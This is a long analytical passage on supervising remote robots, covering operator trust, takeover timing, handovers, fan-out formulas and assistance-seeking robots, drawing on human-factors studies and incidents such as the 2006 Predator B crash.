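Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015), in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, describe a simulation that could properly test how explanations affect trust. A robot scouts buildings for gunmen and toxic chemicals and tells a human teammate whether each building is safe. Researchers can vary the accuracy of its sensors and the content of its explanations independently. They can also make the robot misjudge its own sensors, so that it might report a 67% chance of chemicals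 when the true figure is much lower. A confidence display helps operators tell reliable robots from unreliable ones only if an unreliable robot's figures reflect its unreliability.

Interfaces built on language models need the same test. A model can write a fluent reason for almost any stop, whether or not it has data on the real cause, so its explanations could raise trust in good and bad robots alike. But results from different studies will be hard to combine. de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots and found that ten did not define trust and nine used their own questions to measure it.

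### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether distance lowers trust, researchers could have operators inspect identical mock-ups of a plant room from the same tablet, in four arrangements:

- the robot is in the same room, in plain view;
- the robot is next door, and the operator sees only the tablet;
- the robot is several hundred kilometres away, with the same picture and the same delay;
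- the robot is equally far away, with a slower link and a poorer picture.

A drop in trust between the first two arrangements would come from losing sight of the robot. A drop between the second and third would come from distance itself, and a further drop in the fourth would come from poorer information. The operator should face the same penalty for a stranded robot in every arrangement. Otherwise, caution about having to recover the robot would look like distrust.

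Within each arrangement, some operators would work with a reliable robot and others with an unreliable one. They would get no explanation, an empty one or the true cause of each failure. The researchers would ask operators for predictions like those in the table and record how often they opened the source image before accepting a reading. Checking would take time and missed faults would cost money, so neither accepting every reading nor checking every one would be a good strategy.

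Even the simplest version of such a study, with two robots and two explanations in a single arrangement, would need about 500 people, each giving one score, for an 80% chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation change in the gap. Detecting an equally large overall rise in trust takes a quarter as many people, which may be one reason researchers so often report the rise. Trained operators are too scarce to recruit that many, so each would have to work with both robots over many readings, in an order that varies from person to person.

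Plant owners would do better to pay for cameras and a faster link than for a robot with a face if trust fell only when the picture got worse. If the empty explanation raised trust as much as the one giving the true cause, they should be wary of suppliers who cite higher trust scores as proof that an interface works.

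## Can a remote operator notice a failure and take over in time?

An operator whose trust in a robot is perfectly calibrated can still take over too late. In a takeover, control passes from the robot to the operator after something has gone wrong. This involves several steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Step | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| The fault occurs | The fault is silent: the robot carries on and raises no alarm |
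| A signal reaches the operator | Latency delays the signal, or a dropped link blocks it |
| The operator notices | Vigilance has faded after hours in which nothing happened |
| The operator understands | Situation awareness is poor, or the operator is mistaken about which mode the robot is in |
| The operator chooses a response | The operator misjudges what the robot can do |
| The operator acts | Skills have faded, or a control does something unexpected |
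| The command reaches the robot | Latency or a dropped link again |

The available time runs from the fault to the last moment at which a command can still prevent harm. The takeover succeeds only if

available time > signal + noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + command

Suppose a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second veers off its route. Round-trip latency is 2 seconds, and the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the problem and another 10 to understand it. In those 17 seconds the robot travels 8.5 metres, and the operator still needs time to choose a response and carry it out. If there is a drop 3 metres ahead, the robot would have to move at less than 0.18 metres per second for the operator to have any chance of intervening in time. Eliminating latency would shorten the distance travelled at the original speed by 1 metre, while halving the time needed to understand the problem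 would shorten it by 2.5 metres.

The 15 seconds of human time is an invented figure, and real measurements vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews how long drivers take to resume control of automated cars. The average across studies is 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Those drivers are already in the vehicle, unlike a remote operator. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites initial experiments that suggest takeovers on highly automated inland vessels need more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations.

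### Noticing that something is wrong

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is about people who supervise automated industrial plants. One irony is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to check that the automation is working. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

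She also pointed out that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. A walking robot with a weakening leg motor, for example, might shift its weight to the other legs and look normal until it falls. An alarm helps only if the designers foresaw the fault and gave the robot a way to detect it.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how well people notice such problems. Their 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by giving it a new destination. In three of the systems, the robot got visibly stuck. In the fourth, it kept moving but turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot covered more ground in that system when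 nobody intervened.

The researchers compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced operators. Novices intervened earlier than the others, often before the robot reached the point where it would fail, and the robot then did not explore a significantly larger area than it would have alone. The other two groups waited longer and improved on the robot's own performance. Novices were still about as confident as the experienced operators, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings.

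These results fit the view that operators should know the machine, since someone who knows how a robot usually frees itself can tell a pause from a failure. But the study included only five experienced people. The analysis also seems to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Nobody watched long enough for the study to show how attention fades over a shift.

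### Understanding and choosing

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge argued that people who control a process by hand build up a picture of its current state as they go, while someone who has only been watching has to do this during the emergency. Researchers describe such a person as being out of the loop.

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make route decisions with the help of an expert system. After the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make their next decision than people who had worked by hand. Both groups had taken in the basic information about equally well, but the full-automation group understood its meaning less well. Control room checks that only cover whether operators have seen the data could therefore miss the problem.

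Mode confusion can delay a takeover further. An operator may push the joystick to steer a robot away from a wall while the robot is still in autonomous mode, following its own route and counteracting the steering. The operator might mistake this for a broken motor and lose several more seconds looking for the cause.

Even an operator who understands the fault may disagree with the robot about what to do next. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, survey how robots and their remote operators judge whether ground is passable. The robot uses its sensors on the spot, while the operator has an incomplete and delayed picture. One of the measures they propose compares the point at which each would refuse to go on:

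agreement = 1 − |operator's limit − robot's limit| / range

with zero as the minimum. If the robot accepts slopes of up to 25 degrees, the operator accepts 15, and the range is 20 degrees, agreement is 0.5. This operator would take over on a 20-degree slope that the robot could climb. Feng and colleagues call their measures preliminary. A site could still use this one before a mission to find out where its operators are likely to intervene without need.

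### A lever with two functions

Bainbridge also warned that operators lose manual skills they rarely use. They mostly take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal. She concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most operator training.

The crash of an American drone shows how quickly a takeover can fail at the controls. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, was flying over Arizona for US Customs and Border Protection. Its control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the console in control of the aircraft, the middle position of one lever shut off the fuel. On the camera operator's console, the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stood in the middle.

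The pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the other one. He did not use the checklist, which required him to match the levers first, and the transfer cut off the engine's fuel. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, he saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the second console did not normally show engine data on its main display. Another display mixed engine warnings with many others in no order of urgency, and the station used the same tone for every fault.

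The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. He sent the aircraft on its lost-link route, a preset loop it flies by itself until someone restores the connection. Without an engine, it sank too low for the radio link and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The crew of a similar Coast Guard aircraft had restarted its engine after the same kind of mistake in 2004.

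The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor as the probable cause. The aviation news service AIN (2007) reports that investigators also found that the pilot lacked proficiency. More training might have helped, but changing the controls would be more dependable. After the crash, designers proposed software that blocks a transfer while the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. An inspection robot's console could likewise block a handover of steering until the joystick is centred.

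### When no command can get back

Even an attentive, skilled operator cannot take over once the communication link has failed. Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, carried out six missions in the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. On the sixth, on 20 October, it reached the top floor of the unit 2 building. Its communication cable was damaged on the way back, and the operators had to leave it on the third floor.

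Radio could not have replaced the cable, because the robot received no wireless signals inside the reactor buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Later robots at the plant carried a device that wound the cable automatically, which lowered the risk of a tangle, but they still depended on the cable.

*Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) lists communication failure, operator error and radiation damage as direct causes of robot failures at the plant. Asama, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, recommends combining wired and wireless links and installing wireless equipment in the buildings. He recommends training and displays that improve situation awareness to reduce operator error. He also names two underlying causes: the robots were prototypes, and nobody knew the conditions inside.

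### Takeovers on a simulated ferry

Some of the best measurements of a whole remote takeover come from a simulation of passenger ferries. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues had 32 people supervise automated ferries on a canal in Trondheim from a simulated shore control centre. Half were professional seafarers and half regularly played computer games. In each test, a ferry stopped by itself to let a boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat. The operator had to switch to manual control and steer the ferry clear.

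The researchers varied how much time people had, how many ferries they watched and whether the system warned them. These are the shares of people who took control before the collision:

| Situation | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, with warning | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, no warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, with warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, no warning | 0% | 100% |

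Each combination had at most about eight runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 20 and 60 seconds is still hard to dismiss.

Operators who took control in time did not always do it well. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, roughly 15 metres. Their statistical model estimates that 69% of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Operators did worse at steering afterwards. Averaged over all conditions, the model gives a 12% chance that an operator followed a plan and kept both boats beyond that distance. A test that records only when someone presses the takeover button would miss most of these failures.

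Seafarers did no better than gamers. Both groups were new to this kind of ferry, so experience with a particular machine may still help.

The evidence on vigilance is less clear. The participants watched for either 5 or 30 minutes before the emergency. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the experiment, reports that the longer wait made people more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. This does not necessarily contradict Bainbridge, because she expected attention to fail after about half an hour, and real shifts last much longer. The experimenters also told people to keep watching the screens and made sure that they could see and hear any warning, which made warnings easier to notice than they would be at work.

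### Who should start the switch?

Since people notice some failures late, designers might prefer to let the robot decide when to switch control between itself and the operator. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared switches started by the robot with switches started by the operator in a simulated office. Participants either steered a robot or monitored it while doing a second task. They worked more efficiently and with less effort when the robot started the switches, but they had worse situation awareness than when they started the switches themselves. The study measured awareness by asking people how aware they felt, so these ratings may partly reflect a sense of being in charge.

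This trade-off is awkward for a remote site because the more efficient arrangement leaves the operator less prepared for a fault that the robot does not report. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. But the robot that turned the wrong way in the tunnel had no basis for requesting help, because it was doing well by its own measures.

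The robot and the operator can also both be allowed to start a switch of control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* describes software that does this using a running measure of how well the task is going. The robot can then react to a slow loss of performance that a busy operator might overlook, and the operator can react to problems the measure leaves out. This seems the most sensible arrangement for inspection, provided that a robot requesting a takeover keeps control, or waits in a safe state, until the operator confirms. Otherwise it could give up control when nobody is there to take over.

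### Between shifts and between ship and shore

Operators also hand robots over to one another. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, far longer than the 10 seconds of understanding in the example above. An incoming robot operator needs to know the current mode, the open alarms and the next task. The outgoing operator may be the only one who knows about temporary problems, such as a camera that has been reading too dark since noon.

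Ships have long faced the same problem when a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 captains about such calls. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, though some needed as long as 10. More experienced captains were no faster. In their most stressful cases, the captains surveyed took about 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

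Those averages leave a comfortable margin, but safety depends on how often a slow response coincides with a short deadline. The figures also come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a console doesn't have to make.

In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An officer can mention things that have no alarm. A robot control room might therefore gain more from a short conversation between shifts than from another status screen.

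Inland shipping companies have begun to pass control between ship and shore. For the Dutch infrastructure agency Rijkswaterstaat, Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, worked out how to do this safely. Before a planned handover, they would have the crew and the shore operator do the following:

- agree on the voyage plan;
- test the data link and all the controls;
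- compare instrument readings on board and ashore, including any delay;
- choose a straight stretch of water without traffic, bridges or locks;
- set propulsion to zero and stop the vessel turning;
- have an additional person keep lookout during the switch.

Handing over control should require an action at both ends, so that nobody can trigger it by accident. Records from one supplier showed several planned handovers, with no sign of an emergency just before or after, but these are little evidence of how a sudden handover would go.

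In an emergency, the shore operator may need to give control back to the captain when nobody is in the wheelhouse. Schipper and Hijdra assume that the captain needs at least three minutes to get there, understand the situation and take control. A vessel moving at 10 kilometres per hour would travel 500 metres in three minutes. They would therefore not let the shore operator end remote control instantly unless the vessel can keep itself safe until the captain takes over. If the whole data link fails, the vessel will probably still be moving forward, and perhaps turning, with nobody in command.

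For this reason they want a competent person in the wheelhouse at all times until vessels have a proven automatic fallback. An autopilot that only follows a set track doesn't count as one, because it cannot avoid other boats or a bridge. They also suggest having three independent data channels and ending remote operation when only one is left.

Some companies may accept a less qualified watchkeeper on board. In Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Remote sailing with less crew*, an operator of four remotely controlled vessels says that a watchkeeper without a captain's qualification can stay on the bridge and warn the shore operator while the captain rests. But if the link to shore fails, the shore operator can't help, and the watchkeeper has to be able to steer until the captain arrives.

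### Could the robot make itself safe?

People who would rely on verified software reply that the robot should reach a safe state by itself, so that nobody has to take over within seconds. If the robot in the first example detects its error and stops within one second, it travels at most half a metre. The operator then has until the battery runs down to understand the problem. This is probably the right answer for most faults on a level floor in a mapped plant room.

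However, the robot must first detect the fault, and a safe state must be within reach. Stopping for the first boat put the simulated ferry in danger from the second. The Predator's lost-link route depended on a working engine, and the aircraft could not restart its engine by itself. Even with the engine running, it could not land on its own. If the link never returned, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

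In high radiation, a robot can also fail while it waits for an operator. Asama describes a test of four cameras used with software that combines their images into a view of the robot from above. Under intense gamma radiation, the cameras failed after 23, 54, 82 and 94 minutes. The software could still produce a view after a camera failed, which gives an operator more time. Even so, the robot would do better to retreat along the path it came by than wait, if it can still locate that path.

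Christensen and colleagues are trying to give a vessel better options than stopping while it waits for a person to take over. Their system uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. Other software first marks the open water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths across it. The model then selects either a path or the option to hold position. The vessel moves slowly along the chosen path, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

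The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a fire, a person in the water or a flag that warns of divers. People judged which responses were acceptable and which were best:

| Response | Acceptable | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Path chosen by the model | 68% | 48% |
| Hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Keep to starboard | 50% | 13% |

Holding position was unacceptable in more than half the scenes, though the researchers had chosen scenes with unusual hazards. The model did better, but with only 40 scenes, its true rate of acceptable choices could be from 52% to 80%, and the rate for holding position could be from 31% to 60%. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choice took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute. In the worst case, the vessel ended up 0.9 metres closer.

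The model's slow response is the main difficulty. It typically took 16 seconds to answer in the scene tests, and a slower version took about 30 seconds in trials on the water. If a person can take over in a little more than 20 seconds, the cautious manoeuvre may begin too late to help. Until the manoeuvre begins, the vessel needs a default behaviour, which is likely to be stopping. Christensen and colleagues recommend models that answer in under 10 seconds, which understood the scenes nearly as well.

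The trials on the water consisted of five runs, each with a diving flag. The researchers raised the alert by hand, so the trials did not test whether the vessel would have detected the flag. Each time, a person took over and steered to the dock. The researchers also used these five sessions to study the handover. Operators needed the display to show constantly who was in control. They disliked splitting their attention between map and camera, and preferred a short phrase to a paragraph of reasoning. Five sessions are enough to improve a display, but too few to show that the manoeuvre makes takeovers safer.

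### What would settle it

Researchers would need to time each step of a takeover with trained operators on shifts of normal length. Faults would have to be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes stay alert. Some faults should trigger an alarm, and others, such as a camera that has shifted by a few degrees, should not. The researchers would record when each fault began, when its first sign reached the screen, when the operator reacted, when the robot responded, and whether the takeover prevented harm.

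Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of takeovers succeed would require 299 successes in a row. At one fault per shift, the test would take 299 shifts, which is too many for most laboratories but not for a company with a large fleet. ANYbotics cites 120,000 inspections a month. If one in a thousand needed a person to take over, its customers' logs would contain about 120 takeovers a month. Silent faults would mostly be missing from those logs, so sites would still have to introduce some deliberately.

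The same faults should also occur on robots that stop or retreat without waiting for an operator. If those robots came to no more harm than the ones that wait, operators at such sites would not need to react within seconds and could concentrate on recovering the robot. If silent faults caused most of the harm in both groups, neither faster operators nor better stopping rules would help much, and the money should go into detecting faults.

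## When should the operator step in, and how many robots can one person supervise?

Operators also step in when there is no emergency. A robot may be working normally, but the operator thinks it is searching the wrong corridor or spending too long at a doorway. An operator who is helping one robot is not watching the others, so how often these interventions improve the result matters for staffing too.

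### Sixteen missions with and without an operator

The best field evidence comes from Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They studied 16 missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets, ropes and mannequins. The robots belonged to a team that had tied for the top score in the competition's final and was led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

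The researchers analysed the logs from four of the missions, which were hour-long runs in natural caves. Operators steered by hand only 3.6% of the time, mostly to send robots to new areas, and this led to two extra finds. Because the robots seemed to need so little help, the researchers tested whether they could work without any.

The other 12 missions, each half an hour long, took place at a test site in Brisbane. The two expert operators each had experience of about 100 earlier runs. An operator first led three or four ground robots through a course with 16 hidden objects, and could redirect or steer them at any time. The same operator then watched the robots search the same course by themselves, but still checked every object they reported because their detectors raised many false alarms. Since a person judged the findings in both cases, the experiment compares only ways of moving the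 robots.

| Missions | Found with operator control | Found by robots moving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the robots found after time had run out in mission 8. Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 objects separating the totals. In mission 6 a narrow gap held the robots up, and one that got through did not continue into the area beyond. The operator thought that steering briefly or setting a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. But robots moving autonomously on the same course found 14 objects in mission 8, so their results differed as much between two runs as they did from the operator's.

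The robots also covered about 11% more ground with an operator in control. Two emergency stops occurred with operator control and three without, which is too few to compare. But the operators rated the missions they controlled as significantly more demanding, and in those missions they took an average of 35 seconds longer to open a robot's report of an object. The order of the runs may explain part of that delay, since by the second run the operators had already seen the course and many of its objects.

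An inspection round follows a known route, so sending a robot somewhere more promising helps less. But the operators helped most with blocked passages, which are a problem for both kinds of mission.

### When stepping in does harm

One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots and took control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. The same operator thought that taking over at a tight doorway in mission 8 would probably have done more harm than letting the robot get through by itself. The other operator admitted that he intervened more on a day when robot troubles had put him in a bad mood.

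Steering one robot means neglecting the rest. One operator said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". He got no alert when one robot had a motor fault, and found out only when he eventually checked it and saw that it hadn't moved.

After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they trusted them more and expected to intervene less. Despite all their experience, they had underestimated the robots. Stepping in may have been part of the reason, because an operator who takes over never sees whether the robot would have coped. One of them suggested that new operators start by watching autonomous runs, which would be easy to add to training.

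However, the researchers based their account of these changes on interviews and did not measure trust before and after. A safety pilot with an emergency stop followed every robot, and one operator said he left the worrying to the safety pilots. A remote site has no safety pilot, so the same willingness to leave robots alone could be overtrust.

Robots have improved since 2022, so operators may add less on an easy course today. In the simulator study by Jiang and colleagues, which used the same team's robot software, experienced users gave the robot longer to get out of trouble by itself than novices did. Neither study supports a general rule of stepping in early. An operator who knows the robot should probably let it try first if a failed attempt would only lose time. The operator should probably step in when the robot stops making progress or approaches something it could fall off or get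 caught in.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate, which they called fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then described how to measure it. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops too low, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to put it right. If a robot runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The operator can serve five other robots while the first one runs.

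In the example, one operator could supervise at most six robots, because six would keep the operator busy for the whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four robots would keep the operator busy 67% of the time and five would raise that to 83%, so the sensible limit is four.

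The formula also assumes that help starts the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With two minutes of waiting per intervention, the result falls to 10/4 + 1 = 3.5. This correction is cautious because it counts waiting as work for the operator, who may be helping another robot at the time.

Some waiting is unavoidable even when robots fail independently. Suppose that running times and repair times vary at random around ten and two minutes. A standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer then gives an average wait of about 2.9 minutes with six robots and 1.3 minutes with four. (The model assumes exponentially distributed times, which means many short ones and a few very long ones.)

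Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four armed drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, 35 seconds in a queue behind other drones, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator.

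The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is unreliable, but a planning aid could plausibly distract an operator from the robots.

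Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also found the older formulas too optimistic. One reason is that neglect time combines how long the robot can manage alone with how long the operator chooses to leave it. A robot that can run alone for an hour does not raise fan-out if its operator checks it every five minutes.

Measurements of how many robots one person can supervise vary so much that a figure from one job shouldn't be applied to another. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle at once) of 1.66 in a search-and-rescue task, and 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. In Olsen and Wood's experiments with simple simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting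 Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

An operator can supervise more robots by giving one command to a whole group, which spreads the interaction time over several robots. Perkins found that this makes it harder to see and direct each one. That may be acceptable for a swarm mapping a field, but an inspection operator has to know, for example, which robot took a blurred picture.

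### When all the robots need help at once

Fan-out also relies on robots needing help at different times. Robots at one plant share a wireless network, a map and usually a software version, so one fault can stop them all. If the network fails, the operator can't help any of them until it returns, and then they may all need attention at once.

With six robots and two minutes each, the first gets help at once and the last waits ten minutes. The average wait is five minutes, although the simple formula assumed none. Longer neglect times do not help here, because the robots have already stopped. What matters is how long each can wait safely:

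largest safe number = safe waiting time / IT + 1

rounded down to a whole robot. If a robot can stand in a radioactive cell for only four minutes before it has to move, and each takes two minutes to restart, the limit is three, even though fan-out is six. If the robots can dock themselves and wait for hours, a network failure costs only time. A verified safe state therefore does more for the ratio than a faster operator.

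Sudden demands also affect the operator. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots while sensors recorded their heart rate and sweating. Both rose when something unexpected forced the volunteers to redirect the robots, and stayed fairly steady when tasks ran by themselves. An average over a shift could hide these peaks.

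In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) changed the number of robots between tasks. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones and reported the colour of one that disappeared. Participants were less accurate when the number had just risen by eight than when it had stayed the same. After small decreases, they tended to report a higher workload than the new number alone would explain. An operator who takes over a colleague's robots for a lunch break might therefore be less accurate just after taking them on, and feel a higher workload than expected just after handing them back, though noticing a missing drone is much simpler than supervising an inspection.

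### Robots that ask for help

Robots that ask for help could eliminate much of the longest wait, which happens when nobody has noticed a problem. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied how asking affects the supervisor's trust. In their simulation, a wheeled robot with an arm picked objects off shelves. The researchers varied whether an obstacle made the pick hard, and whether the robot tried it alone or asked the supervisor to do it by joystick. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 97% of easy picks and 75% of hard ones. Supervisors could interrupt an attempt if they expected it to fail.

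From 33 people's choices, the researchers estimated a model in which trust is either high or low and can change after each pick. On hard picks, people left the robot alone 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. The model gives these chances of a change in trust:

| What the robot did | High trust becomes low | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at an easy pick | 0% | 0% |
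| Succeeded at a hard pick | 0% | 64% |
| Failed an easy pick | 71% | 0% |
| Failed a hard pick | 33% | 12% |
| Asked for help with an easy pick | 0% | 0% |
| Asked for help with a hard pick | 0% | 13% |

There is only thin evidence for Mangalindan and colleagues' conclusion that a robot can repair trust by asking for help with hard tasks. The 13% figure has an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, and a failed pick appears to restore trust almost as often as asking does. Their finding that asking does not damage high trust is better supported.

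They then calculated when the robot should ask for help. The team earned 3 points for a successful pick, 1 when the robot asked, and none when the person interrupted, and it lost 4 for a failure. The best policy was never to ask on easy picks, and to ask on hard ones unless the estimated probability that the person's trust was high exceeded about 0.73.

A short calculation explains most of this. If the person doesn't interrupt, a hard pick is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. Interruptions reduce this to 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 with high trust, so the robot should try, and to 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 with low trust, so it should ask. Trying and asking are worth the same when the probability of high trust is about 0.73, the same threshold the researchers found by planning many picks ahead. The policy therefore seems to depend mainly on avoiding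 the next interruption, and hardly at all on rebuilding trust.

Asking for help only when trust is low is a poor rule for a robot beyond reach. The robot fails a quarter of its hard picks regardless of how much the operator trusts it, but a trusting operator would get no request before a risky move. The scoring also deducts only 4 points for a failure. If it deducted more than 5, asking would be the better choice on every hard pick, even with an operator who never interrupted. A robot stranded offshore warrants a far larger penalty than that, relative to a minute of an operator's time.

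In a test with 18 other people, the policy earned a median of 84 points, against 69 for a robot that never asked. Trust scores were also higher, at 50.7 against 44.9. If the success rates were unchanged, a person who never interrupted would average about 81 points, so luck may account for some of the gain. The researchers did not test a robot that always asked on hard picks, so the results don't establish whether estimating trust was worth the effort.

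In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 people supervise the same kind of robot while doing a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. After each pick, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. Trust averaged 7.4 after a success and was only slightly lower, at 7.0, after the robot asked for help. It averaged 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after the person had interrupted.

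Being asked may also have helped people concentrate, because a robot that asks stays still until the person takes over, so they could finish with the ball first. In three of the four conditions in the researchers' model, tracking was about two percentage points better when the robot asked than when it worked alone. In the fourth, it was about two points worse.

With a second task to do, people interrupted the robot 9.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the earlier study without one. The robot was no better at hard picks, so people were probably paying less attention to it. If a site adds robots and sees fewer interventions per robot, that doesn't necessarily mean its operators have become more confident.

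The new policy considered how well the person was doing at the second task, tracking. On hard picks, the robot asked for help whenever tracking went badly, which the researchers took as a sign that the person was watching the robot. When tracking went well, it asked only if trust was low, and the better the tracking, the lower trust had to be before it asked. Among five people, this reduced interruptions from 23 to 16 and raised the median score from 57 to 65.75. But it makes the robot most willing to try a hard pick alone when the person is absorbed in tracking and least likely to see it fail.

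An inspection robot should instead decide whether to ask for help based on how likely it is to fail and how serious the failure would be, and use its estimate of the operator's attention only to decide when to ask. It also has to ask sparingly, because if requests cut the neglect time in the earlier example from ten minutes to five, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. Even then, a robot can't ask for help with a fault it hasn't detected.

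### Is a higher ratio worth the money?

Companies want one operator to supervise many robots because operators are expensive. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes the same motive in the armed forces, where one drone often needed several people and commanders wanted one person to control several drones. SeaBot, a marine robotics company, claims that one operator can oversee several underwater vehicles.

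Supervising several robots at once can save an operator time. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robot arms in parallel as they pushed through cluttered objects. With a five-minute limit per task, twenty tasks would take at most 25 minutes of the person's time instead of 100. However, the arms succeeded less often and took slightly longer to plan.

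Most of the labour saving comes from the first few robots. Supervising two robots instead of one halves the labour cost per robot. Supervising four cuts it by 75% and six by 83%, so the last two add only eight percentage points. If an operator costs £100 an hour, moving from four robots to six saves about £8 per robot for each hour of work. If recovering a stranded robot costs £20,000, one extra stranding in every 2,400 hours of robot operation would cancel that saving.

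Two to four robots per operator therefore seems a reasonable starting point where the robots can stop safely and the site is well mapped. One of Robinson and colleagues' experts put the limit at four for a half-hour mission on their course. Ratios of eight or twelve come from other kinds of task and are weak evidence for inspection. A company might justify them for robots that dock themselves after any fault, but a fan-out calculation that leaves out waiting and shared failures is not enough.

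### Measuring a safe ratio

A site could work out its own limit with one operator and one robot at first, and record:

- how long the robot runs before it needs help, counted from the start of the fault and not from the moment someone notices it;
- how long each intervention takes, including the slowest ones;
- how long the robot waits because the operator is busy, and how long because the operator has not noticed;
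- how often one cause affects several robots;
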